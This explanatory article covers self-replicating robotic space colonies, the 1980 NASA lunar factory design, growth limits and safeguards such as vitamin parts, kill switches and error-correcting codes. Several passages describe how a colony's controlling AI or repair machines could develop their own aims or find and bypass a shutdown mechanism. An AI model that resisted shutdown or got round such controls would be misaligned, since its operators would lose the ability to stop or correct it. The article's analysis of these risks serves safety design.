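# Runaway replication in self-reproducing robotic space colonies, and how such colonies could be monitored

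## Self-replicating space colonies and the ways one could run away

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, builds a working copy of itself from the material around it. The term also covers a factory whose robots can together build a second factory. Engineers have proposed replicators mainly for space, because launches are expensive and one seed, an initial machine or factory that grows on site, might replace thousands of shipments from Earth. The replicating machines at one site, such as a lunar base, an asteroid or a star system, form a colony. All the machines descended from one seed, wherever they are, form a fleet. Runaway replication is replication that continues beyond what the makers intended and that they can no longer stop.

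The physicist J. D. Bernal suggested self-reproducing spacecraft in 1929, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-copying machine in the late 1940s. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) traces the first inklings of such machines back to the late 1600s. Nobody has yet built a replicator that starts from raw rock, and the book's closing chapter, *The Next Evolution*, calls a machine that gathers all its own raw materials "a distant dream".

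### Von Neumann's constructor

Von Neumann started from the puzzle of how living things reproduce without becoming simpler each generation. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another machine needs a full description of it and the equipment to build it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. A self-copying machine also seems to need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

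His answer has four parts. A constructor can build any machine from a suitable description. A copier duplicates descriptions without interpreting them. A controller switches the other two on and off. The fourth part is the stored description, which von Neumann pictured as a tape, and it describes the constructor, copier and controller but not the tape itself. Reproduction then runs as follows:

1. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the tape mark by mark.
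2. The controller starts the constructor, which reads one copy of the tape as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
3. The controller attaches another copy of the tape to the new machine and cuts it loose.

The machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions and once as text to copy. Taylor and Dorin explain in the chapter *From Idea to Reality* that this removes the endless regress, because the tape need not describe itself if the copier supplies the offspring's tape.

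In von Neumann's lectures, the constructor used up the tape it read, so whether growth can run away depends on how many tapes the copier makes. If it makes two, construction consumes one and the offspring leaves with the other, leaving the parent unable to reproduce again. The line continues, but only one machine at a time can reproduce, so the population grows steadily. If the copier makes a third tape and leaves it with the parent, both machines can reproduce and the population grows explosively, doubling each generation.

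The tape can also describe a device that has nothing to do with reproduction, such as a drill or a solar panel, and every machine descended from the first will then build that too. This makes the scheme attractive for industry. The only detailed design that von Neumann mostly completed was for an imaginary grid of square cells, where one machine and its tape would fill about 200,000 cells and new parts appeared out of nothing. He left out fuel, raw materials and repair.

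### Closure and vitamin parts

Closure is the share of its own parts, by mass or by type, that a replicator can make without outside supply. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) reduce closure to whether a factory's output equals or exceeds its own components and input needs. Taylor and Dorin distinguish production closure, which requires that the machine can make every one of its components, from material closure, which requires that it can collect every raw material from its surroundings. A factory on the Moon might have the tools to make copper wire but no copper in the ground around it.

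Vitamin parts are the parts that a replicator needs but cannot make, so someone must send them. They are named after the nutrients that an animal needs but cannot synthesise. Computer chips are the usual example. They weigh almost nothing, but the equipment that makes them is heavy and complex, so a colony could make nearly all of its own mass and still depend on Earth.

That dependence grows with the colony. If a 100-tonne factory makes 99% of its own mass and doubles every year, the first copy needs one tonne of imports. In the tenth year the colony builds 512 copies and needs 512 tonnes, and in the twentieth it needs more than half a million. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in their model of a lunar industry, where the chips alone become too expensive to launch within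 a few decades. They therefore propose starting with crude local machines, comparable to those of the 1700s, and improving them generation by generation until the Moon makes its own chips.

For safety, however, Freitas and Merkle recommend that designers deliberately keep replicators dependent on vitamin parts, since a machine that lacks an essential component cannot multiply in the wild. If those parts are chips, the supplier can stop the colony by withholding them. This control matters most once a colony is large, but by then shipping costs give its owners a strong reason to build a chip factory on site, which would remove the control.

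### Doubling, and what stops it

If every machine in a colony makes one copy in a fixed time T, and both go on copying, the number of machines after time t is

N = 2^(t/T)

where T is the doubling time. The copies need not be identical for this to apply. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), a proposal for factories that astronauts or remote operators would run, defines doubling as a doubling of mass, energy production and machine production.

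A colony that grew from a 100-tonne seed, the size assumed in a 1980 NASA study of a lunar factory, and doubled its mass every year would weigh about 100,000 tonnes after ten years, 100 million after twenty and 100 billion after thirty. If it kept doubling, it would outweigh the Moon, which weighs about 7.3 × 10^19 tonnes, during the sixtieth year. At year fifty it would still have only about 0.15% of the Moon's mass, so an observer who judged the danger by the share of the Moon already consumed would see little wrong until the last decade.

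In practice, a colony could not keep growing this way because energy would run short before material. The Moon receives about 1.3 × 10^16 watts of sunlight. If each 100-tonne copy drew one megawatt, a figure chosen only for illustration, that sunlight could run at most about 13 billion copies, even with no losses. The colony would reach that number after about 34 doublings, having used less than one part in fifty million of the Moon's mass. Nuclear power could raise the limit. Ellery (2025) argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that a replicator could build simple reactors from lunar materials.

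Scarce elements may limit growth sooner, since a colony can grow only as fast as the supply of its scarcest necessary ingredient allows. In the 1990s the engineer Robert Zubrin argued that the Moon had too little hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon for manufacturing settlements. Metzger and colleagues reply that ice at the lunar poles contains large quantities of all three. That would supply a base near the poles, but a colony elsewhere would have to haul its carbon across the surface.

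Transport also slows growth. Machines in the middle of a colony soon exhaust the ground beneath them and depend on ore from the edge. If the edge advances at a constant speed, the colony's area grows with the square of time. In ten times as long, it covers a hundred times the area, far less than it would if it kept doubling. These limits rule out a colony that consumes the whole Moon, but a colony that reached the sunlight limit described above would already be using all the sunlight that reaches the surface.

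Between stars, travel speed limits replication, because copies cannot reach new material faster than they can fly to it. However fast they multiply on arrival, the fleet stays inside a sphere whose radius is speed times elapsed time. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) uses this fact to simplify his model of expansion across the universe, since later generations that travel at the same speed as the first cannot overtake the front that the original seed set moving. The number of stars reached therefore grows with the cube of time. At a tenth of the speed of light, a fleet covers a sphere 100 light-years in radius after a thousand years. At the density of stars near the Sun, that sphere holds about 17,000 stars, whereas a count that started at one and doubled every year would have 302 digits by then. Doubling the sphere's volume takes another 260 years, and the next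 doubling takes longer.

### The Fermi paradox

Cubic growth is still fast compared with the age of the galaxy. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across and more than ten billion years old. A fleet moving at a tenth of light speed could cross it in about a million years, plus the time it spent copying itself at each stop. Many stars that might have habitable planets are older than the Sun, so other civilisations, if they are at all common, have had ample time to get here. Yet nobody has found any sign of them. This conflict is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is usually credited with asking "where are they?"

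Replicators make the paradox harder to resolve because they rule out several easy answers. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that copies itself at each star and sends the copies onward. Ellery points out that its makers pay only for the first probe, so the expense of visiting billions of stars no longer explains why nobody has come. The disappearance of the makers doesn't explain it either, since the probes could carry on without them. If the explanation is restraint, it has to hold for every civilisation that ever had the means, because one exception would be enough to undermine it. Frank Tipler concluded in 1980 that other intelligent beings do not exist.

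The paradox also applies beyond our galaxy. Kipping calculates that expansions at a tenth of light speed, with launches possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, would by now have filled half the universe if they had begun more often than about once per million galaxies. His deliberately simple model assumes that expansion never stalls. Other models, in which settlements die out or some destinations are unsuitable, leave large empty regions where we might live. Kipping and Ellery both answer that these explanations apply better to living settlers than to machines, which need ore and energy rather than a pleasant climate. That seems right, but it doesn't address the possibility that the machines break down.

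### Four routes to runaway replication

A colony can grow large without being a runaway, since its makers may want it large. Control can fail in at least four ways, and a safeguard that works well against one may be useless against another.

In the simplest kind of runaway, the machines work correctly but keep following an order that should have ended. Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", which Freitas and Merkle quote at length, describes automatic factories that continue to strip the land after a war because nobody can tell them it is over. Each factory keeps to its own territory, but nothing limits the network as a whole. The same could happen to a real colony if it were ordered to expand until a certain number of solar panels had reached Earth, and the delivery ships then stopped flying. Perfect copying makes this worse, because every descendant inherits the mistaken instruction.

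Evolution is the opposite case, in which the instruction was sound and a copy departs from it. A mutation, in a replicator, is a copying error that passes on to later copies. Natural selection requires three conditions:

- **Inheritance:** offspring resemble their parents.
- **Variation:** the machines differ from one another in ways that offspring can inherit.
- **Differences in reproduction:** some variants leave more copies than others because of those differences.

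Von Neumann's machine can meet all three. Damage to the machine's body usually stops it from reproducing properly, and the tape does not record the damage, but offspring do inherit errors in the tape. An error in the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually makes the offspring sterile, while offspring with an error in the description of the additional device reproduce as before and pass the error on. This is a problem for safety because a machine does not need a copying limit in order to reproduce. Unless the designers tie the limit to some essential function, an error that breaks it leaves the mutant unharmed and removes the only restraint on its reproduction.

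Software replicators have evolved in this way. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built in the early 1990s, programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. Faster copiers spread, and so did parasites that used their neighbours' code to reproduce. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) describes a similar result from 1999 with evoloops, self-copying patterns on a grid. It reserves "self-replication" for exact copying and uses "self-reproduction" where variation can occur. In both systems, copying was easy and generations were short. *More Recent Developments*, another of Taylor and Dorin's chapters, reports that no physical self-copying machine has come close to significant evolution in practice.

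Designers can also try to remove one of the conditions. They can prevent inheritance by having the machines store no description and build only from instructions broadcast to them, which Freitas and Merkle favour. They can prevent variation by having the machine check each copy and discard faulty ones, or by encrypting the description so that any error turns it into nonsense. They can prevent differences in reproduction by having an outside supplier allot the same number of vitamin parts to every machine. But a colony in unfamiliar terrain may need to adapt. The 1980 NASA study, as quoted in *More Recent Developments*, held that such machines would probably need "a certain amount of automatic or self-reprogramming". If a parent passes what it has learned to its offspring, heritable variation returns even when the copying is flawless.

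The size of the fleet matters too. If one copying in a billion lets through an error that disables a colony's response to a stop order, then thirty doublings, which involve about a billion copyings, would be expected to produce one such mutant. The mutant gains no advantage while the other colonies are still growing. Even if it copied itself every eleven months instead of every twelve, it would need 330 years to match the others in number, and the energy would have run out long before. But once the makers order a halt and the rest obey, only the mutant and its descendants keep copying. With a doubling time of one year, they equal the halted population in thirty years.

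Someone may also make a colony run away on purpose. A state or a group could release replicators as a weapon, or seize a colony that others built for peaceful ends. Freitas and Merkle think that the defences people have developed against harmful organisms have mechanical counterparts that should work at least as well. But they were thinking mainly of molecular machines on Earth, where the defender is close by. Some safeguards against evolution even make a colony easier to steal, because if every machine obeys one broadcast, a thief only needs to seize the transmitter to control them all.

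Foresight's *Self-replicating machines and risk*, a short note from a nanotechnology think tank, goes further and rejects self-replication as a measure of danger. It compares two imaginary factories. One turns simple chemicals into tiny building blocks and assembles products from them, but cannot copy itself. The other only snaps ready-made blocks together, and can copy itself easily because most of the manufacturing is done before the blocks arrive. A hostile government would gain far more from the first factory. The example is a good one, though it really shows that the danger depends on the supplies a replicator needs. A machine that needs manufactured blocks stops when deliveries stop, while one with full closure on an asteroid can continue because it makes everything it needs from local material.

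Lastly, a colony could run away through its own decisions. A colony far from home needs some ability to plan, and its plans may come to serve aims its founders never had, even without a copying error or an outside attacker. Taylor and Dorin discuss two ways this might happen. Machines might redesign themselves, each version producing a more capable successor, or selection might gradually favour machines whose behaviour serves their own survival and reproduction. Ellery accepts that a replicating probe needs a capable AI, and adds that its makers must constrain that AI so that it does no harm.

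*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) is more hopeful, predicting that an AI in charge of space industry would keep replication slow and auditable because it would regard uncontrolled copying as a major risk. That may be true of an AI that expects to share space with whatever it builds, but it is less certain for a daughter colony with its own AI and its own star. If the colony were ten light-years away, its founders would learn of a change in its policy ten years later, and their reply would take another ten years to arrive. A colony that doubled every year could grow about a millionfold in those twenty years, if its local resources allowed it.

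## The self-replicating lunar factory

The Moon is just over a light-second away, so the owners of a colony there could learn of trouble almost as soon as it began. Engineers have also designed lunar replicators in more detail than any others. The most complete design came from a ten-week NASA summer study in 1980, which Freitas and Gilbreath published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982).

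Freitas and Merkle trace the study to a NASA working group that considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon with 100 tonnes of machinery. The work would take 6,000 years, or less than 20 if the machinery could copy itself. The leaders of the summer study wanted to avoid self-replication because they thought it too controversial, but NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, insisted on it, and four participants formed a separate team to design a replicating factory. Frosch left after the change of president in 1981, and the new leadership chose not to fund the plan.

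### The seed and its machinery

The team drew up two versions. One is a complete factory that builds copies of itself on neighbouring plots. The other is a 100-tonne seed that lands, unpacks and spreads outward as a disc, and can later build more seeds. *Feasibility*, the engineering part of the report, includes a mass budget for the seed.

Robots would first level the ground, and five paving machines would melt the soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight. They would take a year to build a platform 120 metres across. Mining robots would then strip soil from a ring-shaped pit around the platform. A chemical plant would separate the soil into minerals and dissolve them in acid to recover metals and other elements. A fabrication plant would cast and laser-cut parts, including electronic ones, and assembly robots would build these into new machines at the rim. The mining robots would tip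 the leftover slag along the inner edge of the pit so the factory could extend over ground it had already mined. A canopy of solar cells would cover the whole disc, with the main computer at its centre.

The nominal seed draws 1.7 megawatts and makes 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year. The team first chose the mass and the year as trial values, then estimated whether the machinery would fit. Their estimates ranged from 63 to 146 tonnes, and they tentatively concluded that it would. They put the solar canopy at 22 tonnes and the paving robots at 12, but most of the uncertainty was in the chemical plant, which might weigh 15 tonnes or 76, and the fabrication plant, which might weigh anything from 137 kilograms to 20 tonnes. The team knew least about the fabrication plant, although replication depends on it most because it has to make the parts of every other machine as well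 as its own.

### Planned growth

The growth table in *Feasibility* allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the two-week lunar night. A factory that doubles every working year therefore doubles every two calendar years. By the tenth working year the colony would amount to 512 seeds and make 51,200 tonnes a year.

The colony could grow faster if every factory helped to build the next one instead of working alone on its own copy, because each new factory would start work sooner. The colony would then multiply by about 2.7 each working year instead of 2, and by the tenth year it would amount to more than 12,000 seeds. By the eighteenth year it would make about 3.7 billion tonnes a year, close to the team's estimate for all human industry. If nothing else stopped it, the colony would reach three billion seeds, enough to cover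 the Moon, in the twenty-third working year.

The team planned for far smaller numbers. In one scheme, each factory builds three copies at once and then turns to useful production, and the field stops at 40 factories after three generations. In another, each factory builds its three copies one after another, which gives 326 factories after nine rounds. The limit of three copies per factory does little to slow growth, since nine rounds without it would give 512 factories. Under that limit alone, the field would keep growing by about 84% a round. Growth ends only because the planners also fix the number of generations.

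### The cost of the last tenth

The report mentions closure of 90 to 96%, but it takes that figure from earlier studies of space factories that did not replicate. For its own design the team calculated how much soil the factory would have to dig to obtain each chemical element it needed:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the finished machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 93%. R is the number of kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of machine. On the team's figures for lunar soil, R is about 4 for the iron in a machine that is half iron, and about 750 for the copper if the same machine is 1% copper. The plant can extract all the elements from the same soil, so the total needed is the largest amount required for any one element.

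A factory built from only 18 elements could get all of them from 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, while one built from the mixture of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s would need 2,984 kilograms. In every case the team examined, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil would supply 90% of the mass. The last tenth requires ten to a thousand times as much digging, and the team concluded that importing the final 5 to 10% might be cheaper.

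These figures cover only elements, and making a computer chip from pure silicon takes many more steps. The team offered a general argument for manufactured parts instead of an inventory. It argued that machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, which a finite number of operations can make, so a finite set of machines is enough. That is true, but the set might be enormous, and the team acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

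### Switching the factory off

The team suggested two controls for full-sized factories. The copying instructions could end replication after a set number of generations. Earth could also send a signal over a special channel to cut the main power line of one factory, a group or all of them. The team expected control to be "comparatively easy" because a factory generates energy in a few places and distributes it, whereas an organism generates energy in every cell.

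The team was less confident about replicators weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes. Once a large population of these had built up, it might be almost physically impossible for people to control. As a fallback, the team proposed either predator machines that would dismantle one kind of replicator or replicators that would become infertile when crowded. They argued that a steady supply of predators could hold down an exponentially growing population, provided that destruction is much faster than replication. The predators would also have to start early, because their numbers would grow steadily and fall behind a replicator population that kept doubling.

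Another idea was to sell "mule" factories that could manufacture but lacked some element essential for replication, but the team recognized that this would invite a black market in kits that restored the missing ability.

They also asked how simple a machine could be and still find and get round a disabling mechanism inside itself. They reached no firm conclusion, but thought it would need at least four abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs, and rebuilding its own hardware if the mechanism were physical. A machine that lacked any of these probably could not get round the mechanism. They left open whether a machine with all four could.

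A replicating factory needs much of this for its ordinary work. The team wanted it to repair itself, plan new power sources and adapt its copies to new sites. A repair robot that can replace a faulty power switch can also bypass a working one. Leaving the switch out of the factory's stored plans would not help much, because Richard Laing, a member of the team, had already designed machines that copy themselves by examining their own bodies. The remote power cut therefore looks reliable for a factory with simple controls, but less reliable the more independently the factory can think and repair itself.

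The report contains a way around this problem, although the team did not present it mainly as a safety measure. Workers on Earth could operate the factory by remote control. The factory would make its own parts but depend on the workers for instructions, so they could halt replication by no longer sending any. However, people could also come to depend on a colony. The team asked whether, even in 1980, people could unplug all their computers, and a colony that supplied much of the world's metal or electricity would be just as hard to give up.

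### Printing motors and electronics

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has spent years on a newer design based on two components, the electric motor and the vacuum tube. A vacuum tube is an older electronic device that controls a current between electrodes in an airless glass or ceramic shell. Miners, printers and assembly arms are all arrangements of motors under electronic control. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) argues that if a colony could print motors and electronics from local material, it could build the rest of its machines too.

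His chemistry uses a short list of common minerals, found on the Moon or in asteroids:

| Source | Main products | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anorthite, a common mineral of the lunar highlands | Aluminium, alumina, silica | Structures, wiring, ceramics, glass |
| Olivine | Silica, magnesia, iron oxide | Glass, ceramics, magnetic materials |
| Pyroxene | Silica, magnesium chloride, talc | Glass, solid lubricant |
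| Asteroid metal | Iron, nickel, cobalt | Steel, magnets, electrodes in vacuum tubes |
| Carbon compounds and water, with silicon | Silicone plastics and oils | Insulation, seals, lubrication |

The colony reduces pure metal oxides to metal by a single method, the Metalysis FFC process. The oxide, pressed and baked into a solid block, forms one electrode in a bath of molten calcium chloride at 900 to 1,000 °C. A current draws the oxygen out towards a graphite electrode, where it combines with carbon. The metal never melts and comes out as a powder that can go straight into a 3D printer. Further reactions recover the carbon to rebuild the graphite, so oxygen is the only by-product.

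A colony that uses vacuum tubes doesn't need a chip factory. Ellery said in *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, a Space.com report, that making solid-state electronics on the Moon would be "virtually impossible". But his tubes need tungsten and nickel, which are scarce in ordinary lunar soil. By the 1980 team's figures, producing one kilogram of nickel requires more than six tonnes of soil, and one kilogram of tungsten about 3,000 tonnes. This scarcity helps to explain his interest in asteroid metal.

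Weight is another difficulty. The 1980 team estimated, probably on the high side, that the seed's computers would need 272 billion bits of memory. At one milligram per bit, the memory would weigh 272 tonnes, nearly three times as much as the seed. Ellery proposes analogue neural networks, circuits that compute with continuously varying signals, because they need fewer tubes. Nobody has shown that such a circuit could run a factory.

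By 2022 his group had deposited molten aluminium on silicone plastic, a step towards printing metal and insulation together. They had also printed a working electric motor, but its coils were wound wire and it needed some hand assembly. They had used an earlier motor and printed gears to make two hinged panels perform a simple self-assembly. They had not printed a vacuum tube. Carleton University lists work from 2024 on a reactor for extracting aluminium from lunar soil and on printed components for robots. Ellery has also presented Kapvik, a 32-kilogram prototype mining rover with a scoop. These results are useful, but calling the replicator "imminent" was optimistic when its electronics had yet to be printed.

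### Starting with machines from Earth

Metzger and colleagues propose a gradual route that would land about 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over some 20 years. People on Earth would operate it at first and send whatever parts the machines could not yet make. By the end, the industry would weigh 156 tonnes and include 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tonnes landed instead and faster manufacturing, the model gives as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. The industry would stop needing further supplies only after this stage.

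The 1980 seed would have to work almost completely from the start, and its designers would learn whether it did only once it was on the Moon. Under Metzger's plan, the owners could watch several generations of machines before any could operate without supplies from Earth, and could withhold the next shipment if something went wrong. They would lose that control once the plan succeeded and the machines no longer needed the shipments.

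### A metallurgist's objections

Peter Marinko, a metallurgist who worked in industrial process engineering, thinks all such designs give too little attention to the factory itself. Marinko (2026) made four objections in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, published on the website Centauri Dreams in July. He was writing about interstellar probes, but three of the four objections also apply to a lunar factory.

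He begins with ore sorting. Plants on Earth concentrate useful minerals by letting them settle or float in water, or by separating them by density in other fluids. An asteroid has no water to spare and almost no gravity. Magnetic and electrostatic methods could work in principle, but nobody has shown them at industrial scale, and they work poorly on the fine, clinging, charged dust that covers such bodies. The Moon has a sixth of Earth's gravity, which helps, and readers suggested spinning the equipment on an asteroid to imitate gravity. Freitas and Merkle describe a project that partly demonstrated a waterless way to sort lunar soil into magnetic material, other conductors and insulators. Dust remains a serious problem. Ellery's *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016) sets it aside because it affects all lunar machinery, but a replicator would have to handle far more dust than a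 rover does.

The next objection is that smelting needs chemicals to remove oxygen from the ore, and furnace linings that survive the heat. Manufacturers make those linings in other furnaces, and Marinko knows of no study that has worked through this loop from raw soil in enough detail. Ellery's process partly answers this because it runs well below the melting point of iron, but it still needs a vessel for the molten salt, and the salt is hard to obtain. On the 1980 soil figures, making one tonne of calcium chloride would take the chlorine from about 27,000 tonnes of lunar soil. The process does not consume the salt, but every new factory needs its own supply, and any that leaks must be replaced. A lunar colony might therefore depend on Earth for salt as well as chips.

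Marinko then argues that the few per cent missing from full closure are the hardest things to make, such as semiconductors, precision bearings and sensors. He adds the insulation on ordinary wire, which on Earth is nearly always a plastic derived from oil. Insulation is the easiest of these to answer, because Ellery's materials include glass, ceramics and silicone, and several readers pointed out that carbon-rich asteroids contain raw material for plastics. Semiconductors are much harder, because a modern chip factory uses tens of thousands of specialised inputs. One reader who accepted most of the plan still called chips by far the biggest hurdle. Vacuum tubes might avoid the need for chips, but they would be larger and provide less computing power, and nobody has yet measured these drawbacks on a complete factory.

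His last objection is that a probe would deteriorate with age. Engineers have almost no experience of machines that have run for more than about 50 years, and Marinko expects a probe to spend tens of thousands of years in flight. Over that time radiation damages materials, solder joints slowly change and metal whiskers cause short circuits. The objection is weaker for faster probes. At a tenth of light speed, which Ellery assumes, a probe would reach the nearest star in about 42 years, and the Voyager spacecraft have already run for longer than that. A lunar factory's journey takes only days, but to grow, the factory still has to build machines faster than they wear out. If a tenth of its machinery wears out each year and it can make only a tenth of its own mass in that time, it will not grow.

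Marinko asked for a process flowsheet, showing every input and output, for turning even simple iron ore into finished machine parts without supplies from Earth. One reader replied that drawing one would not be difficult, but did not provide one. Ellery's sets of reactions come closest to such a flowsheet, though they don't specify how large the vessels must be or how long their linings last. Marinko accepts that physics permits a replicator, and his objections don't prove that one is impossible, but they show how much ordinary industrial engineering remains to be done.

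### What exists in 2026

The 1980 team proposed four stages of demonstration that are still a good measure of progress. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy would then have to make another copy. In the second, the robot would also build useful products. In the third, it would have to make every part itself from feedstock such as metal bars and sheets. In the fourth, it would start from soil and ore.

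Laboratory work has covered parts of the first stage, including simple computers that assembled copies of themselves from individual logic gates. The RepRap, a 3D printer that can print many of its own plastic parts, partly achieves the third. Work on the final stage consists of separate processes. *From Early Concepts to Lunar Hypertelescopes* (2026) describes building elements that researchers have made from simulated lunar soil by baking, microwave heating and 3D printing. These could be used for landing pads and shielding, but a factory would need much more to copy itself.

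Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, models a pilot plant that makes 100 tonnes of goods a year at an off-world settlement. The plant takes three years to start up and cuts total deliveries from Earth over ten years from 1,000 tonnes to 419, but it still needs imported inputs. He considers such pilot plants a credible goal for the next 10 to 20 years, given sustained investment, and expects that renewing a broad range of industrial equipment will take decades more. He accounts for each class of equipment separately, because extra structural material cannot replace a missing sensor.

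### What closure means for runaway replication

How soon a colony stops growing once Earth withholds vitamin parts depends on its stock and its closure. The number of new factories it can still build is

n = V / ((1 − c) × m)

where V is the mass of vitamin parts in stock, c is the closure by mass and m is the mass of one factory. Suppose that a colony of 100-tonne factories has 40 tonnes of parts in store. At 96% closure each new factory uses four tonnes of them, so the colony can build ten more. At 99.9% it can build 400, and at 99.99% it can build 4,000. The danger therefore rises slowly at first and then very steeply as closure approaches 100%, where supply no longer sets any limit.

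Existing machines need spare parts too, so a colony without supplies would eventually shrink. If a tenth of its remaining factories failed each year and the colony could not replace them, half would be gone in about seven years. Salvaging chips from broken machines would slow the decline.

Measuring closure by mass can mislead because chips weigh so little. If a colony lacks only chips, learning to make them might raise its closure only from 99.99% to 100%, but it would no longer need Earth. An inspector would therefore learn more from a list of the parts a colony cannot make than from its overall closure. A colony with a large stock of imported parts could also keep replicating after shipments stop. A supplier who wants to be able to stop the colony therefore has to send parts in small batches, even though large shipments would be more convenient and would protect the factory against delays.

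## Limiting copies: generation counters, kill switches and error correction

Withholding vitamin parts can stop a colony only while it still needs them, so engineers have also looked for limits that could be built into the machines. Ellery has done much of this work, although he doubts that runaway replication is very realistic. In Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, he accepts that replicators could spread like a virus, but only while their resources last. He took up the problem partly because people ask him about it more than anything else.

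In 2019, Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* proposed six safeguards for a lunar replicator. They were modelled on naval air defence, in which an attacker who gets past the fighter patrol still faces several kinds of missiles and guns. The most drastic safeguard would take reproduction away from the machines altogether.

### Central manufacture

Under this arrangement one plant would build every new machine, and the machines would do all the other work. Eiben had already proposed something similar for evolving robots. In his scheme, EvoSphere, robots can combine their stored designs freely, but only a central "birth clinic" can build a robot from a design. If the operators dislike the results, they can close the clinic, which stops all reproduction but leaves existing robots running.

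This would stop a runaway whether it came from an outdated order, a copying error or a machine's own decision, because no machine could be added without the plant. It would do less against theft, since a thief who seized the plant would control all production. The owners also couldn't be sure that there would never be a second plant, because robots that can mine, smelt and assemble have most of the skills they would need to build one.

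Ellery and Eiben reject central manufacture for a different reason: output would not grow exponentially. A plant that makes fifty machines this year makes fifty next year, no matter how many are already working.

*Approaches to limiting self-replication* (Sitaker, 2016) suggests two milder limits. In the first, each finished robot would not start until a person fitted a fuse. At a minute each, two million fuses would take one person about seventeen working years, which is manageable, but a colony that can make motors could probably develop a way to make fuses. In the second, one type of machine could build only a second type, which could build only the first. Growth would then stop unless both construction programs and both sets of materials were present.

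### Salt and metals as kill switches

Ellery and Eiben put more trust in the ability to cut off two supplies. Earth would send the colony salt, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. Without it, the colony could not renew the molten bath in which it extracts metals, or make silicone plastics and transparent glass. A depot near the lunar south pole would supply tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material, which the colony would need for motor magnets, tool steel and the cathodes of its vacuum tubes.

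Like central manufacture, these switches still work on a machine whose internal limits have failed, because a mutant needs salt as much as its parent did. *Self-Replication and Self-Assembly for Manufacturing* shows the principle in a simulation called JohnnyVon 2.0, where copying stops when the free parts run out.

However, by the 1980 NASA team's figures, the 4,500 tonnes of soil needed for one copy of its leanest factory would contain enough chlorine for roughly 170 kilograms of the salt in the bath. A colony that learned to collect this scarce chlorine might keep copying itself, but more slowly.

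Biologists have seen this kind of safeguard fail. *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments* (Gallagher, Patel and colleagues, 2015) describes a strain of *E. coli* that could not make biotin, a vitamin it needs. The bacteria needed added biotin to grow in a medium of known ingredients, but not in media based on blood or soil, which already contained enough.

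Recycling also weakens a kill switch that relies on stopping deliveries from Earth. Ellery's *Life without organic molecules* describes an entire industrial metabolism with recycling loops that minimize material waste. The better these loops work, the longer existing factories can run after deliveries stop.

Ellery and Eiben themselves raise two problems with this approach. Central depots become traffic bottlenecks as the fleet grows, which gives managers a reason to open more depots or let colonies build up stocks. The switches also work only where colonies can't get the withheld material locally. Withholding salt would not work on Mars, and a colony on a metal asteroid would have its own nickel.

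### Machines that cannot learn or transmit

An artificial neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the strengths of the connections between its neurons. Ellery and Eiben proposed training the weights in advance and fixing them in the circuit. They had built a two-neuron circuit that steered a small desktop robot round obstacles, a much simpler task than running a factory. Fixed weights defend against a colony developing aims of its own, but they also prevent a parent from passing learned behaviour to its offspring.

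No two printed circuits come out exactly alike, so each needs some adjustment before it works properly. But a circuit that can adjust its own weights can also learn. Ellery and Eiben call this a quandary and do not resolve it. A central workshop could tune each circuit and then lock it, but every new machine would have to pass through that workshop. Locking the weights would also not prevent copying errors. If an error changes the stored weights, every descendant behaves differently, although none of them has learned anything.

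They also considered letting machines learn or evolve within limits, but were sceptical because they thought partial control was more dangerous than none, since it offers "an illusion of control". The same objection applies to a network with fixed weights and a little room for tuning.

The machines would also be able to receive signals but not send them to one another. This would keep them from pooling their computing power into something more capable than any one of them, and it would stop a changed program from spreading by radio. Ellery and Eiben say little about how to enforce this ban. Machines that work side by side can exchange information without radio, by moving objects or leaving marks. The receiver is also a weakness, since it would accept a thief's forged command as readily as a genuine one. If the ban covered messages to the owners, a machine could not report its own faults,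 and the owners would have to rely on outside inspection to find them.

### Correcting errors in the description

Error-correcting codes defend against mutation by adding redundant information to the stored description, so that the machine can find and repair mistakes.

The simplest code stores everything three times. Before it uses or copies a bit, the machine compares the three versions and takes the majority. If each version has an independent chance p of being wrong, the vote goes wrong only when at least two versions fail together:

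3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

The factor of 3 appears because there are three ways to pick the two faulty versions. Ellery and Eiben give one error in a million bits as typical for spacecraft communications. At that rate, the vote would fail about three times in a trillion. They suggest using five versions, modelled on the Space Shuttle's five computers, which would reduce the failure rate to about 10p³, or one in a hundred thousand trillion. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans*, which survives extreme radiation, similarly keeps four to ten copies of its genome.

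The machine must repair the outvoted version as well as overrule it. If it leaves faults in place and passes them to its offspring, each version's chance of being wrong grows to about 20p after twenty generations, and the vote fails 400 times as often. The three versions must also come from three separate readings. If the parent misreads a bit once and writes the result three times, all three of the offspring's versions contain the same error, and the vote can't correct it.

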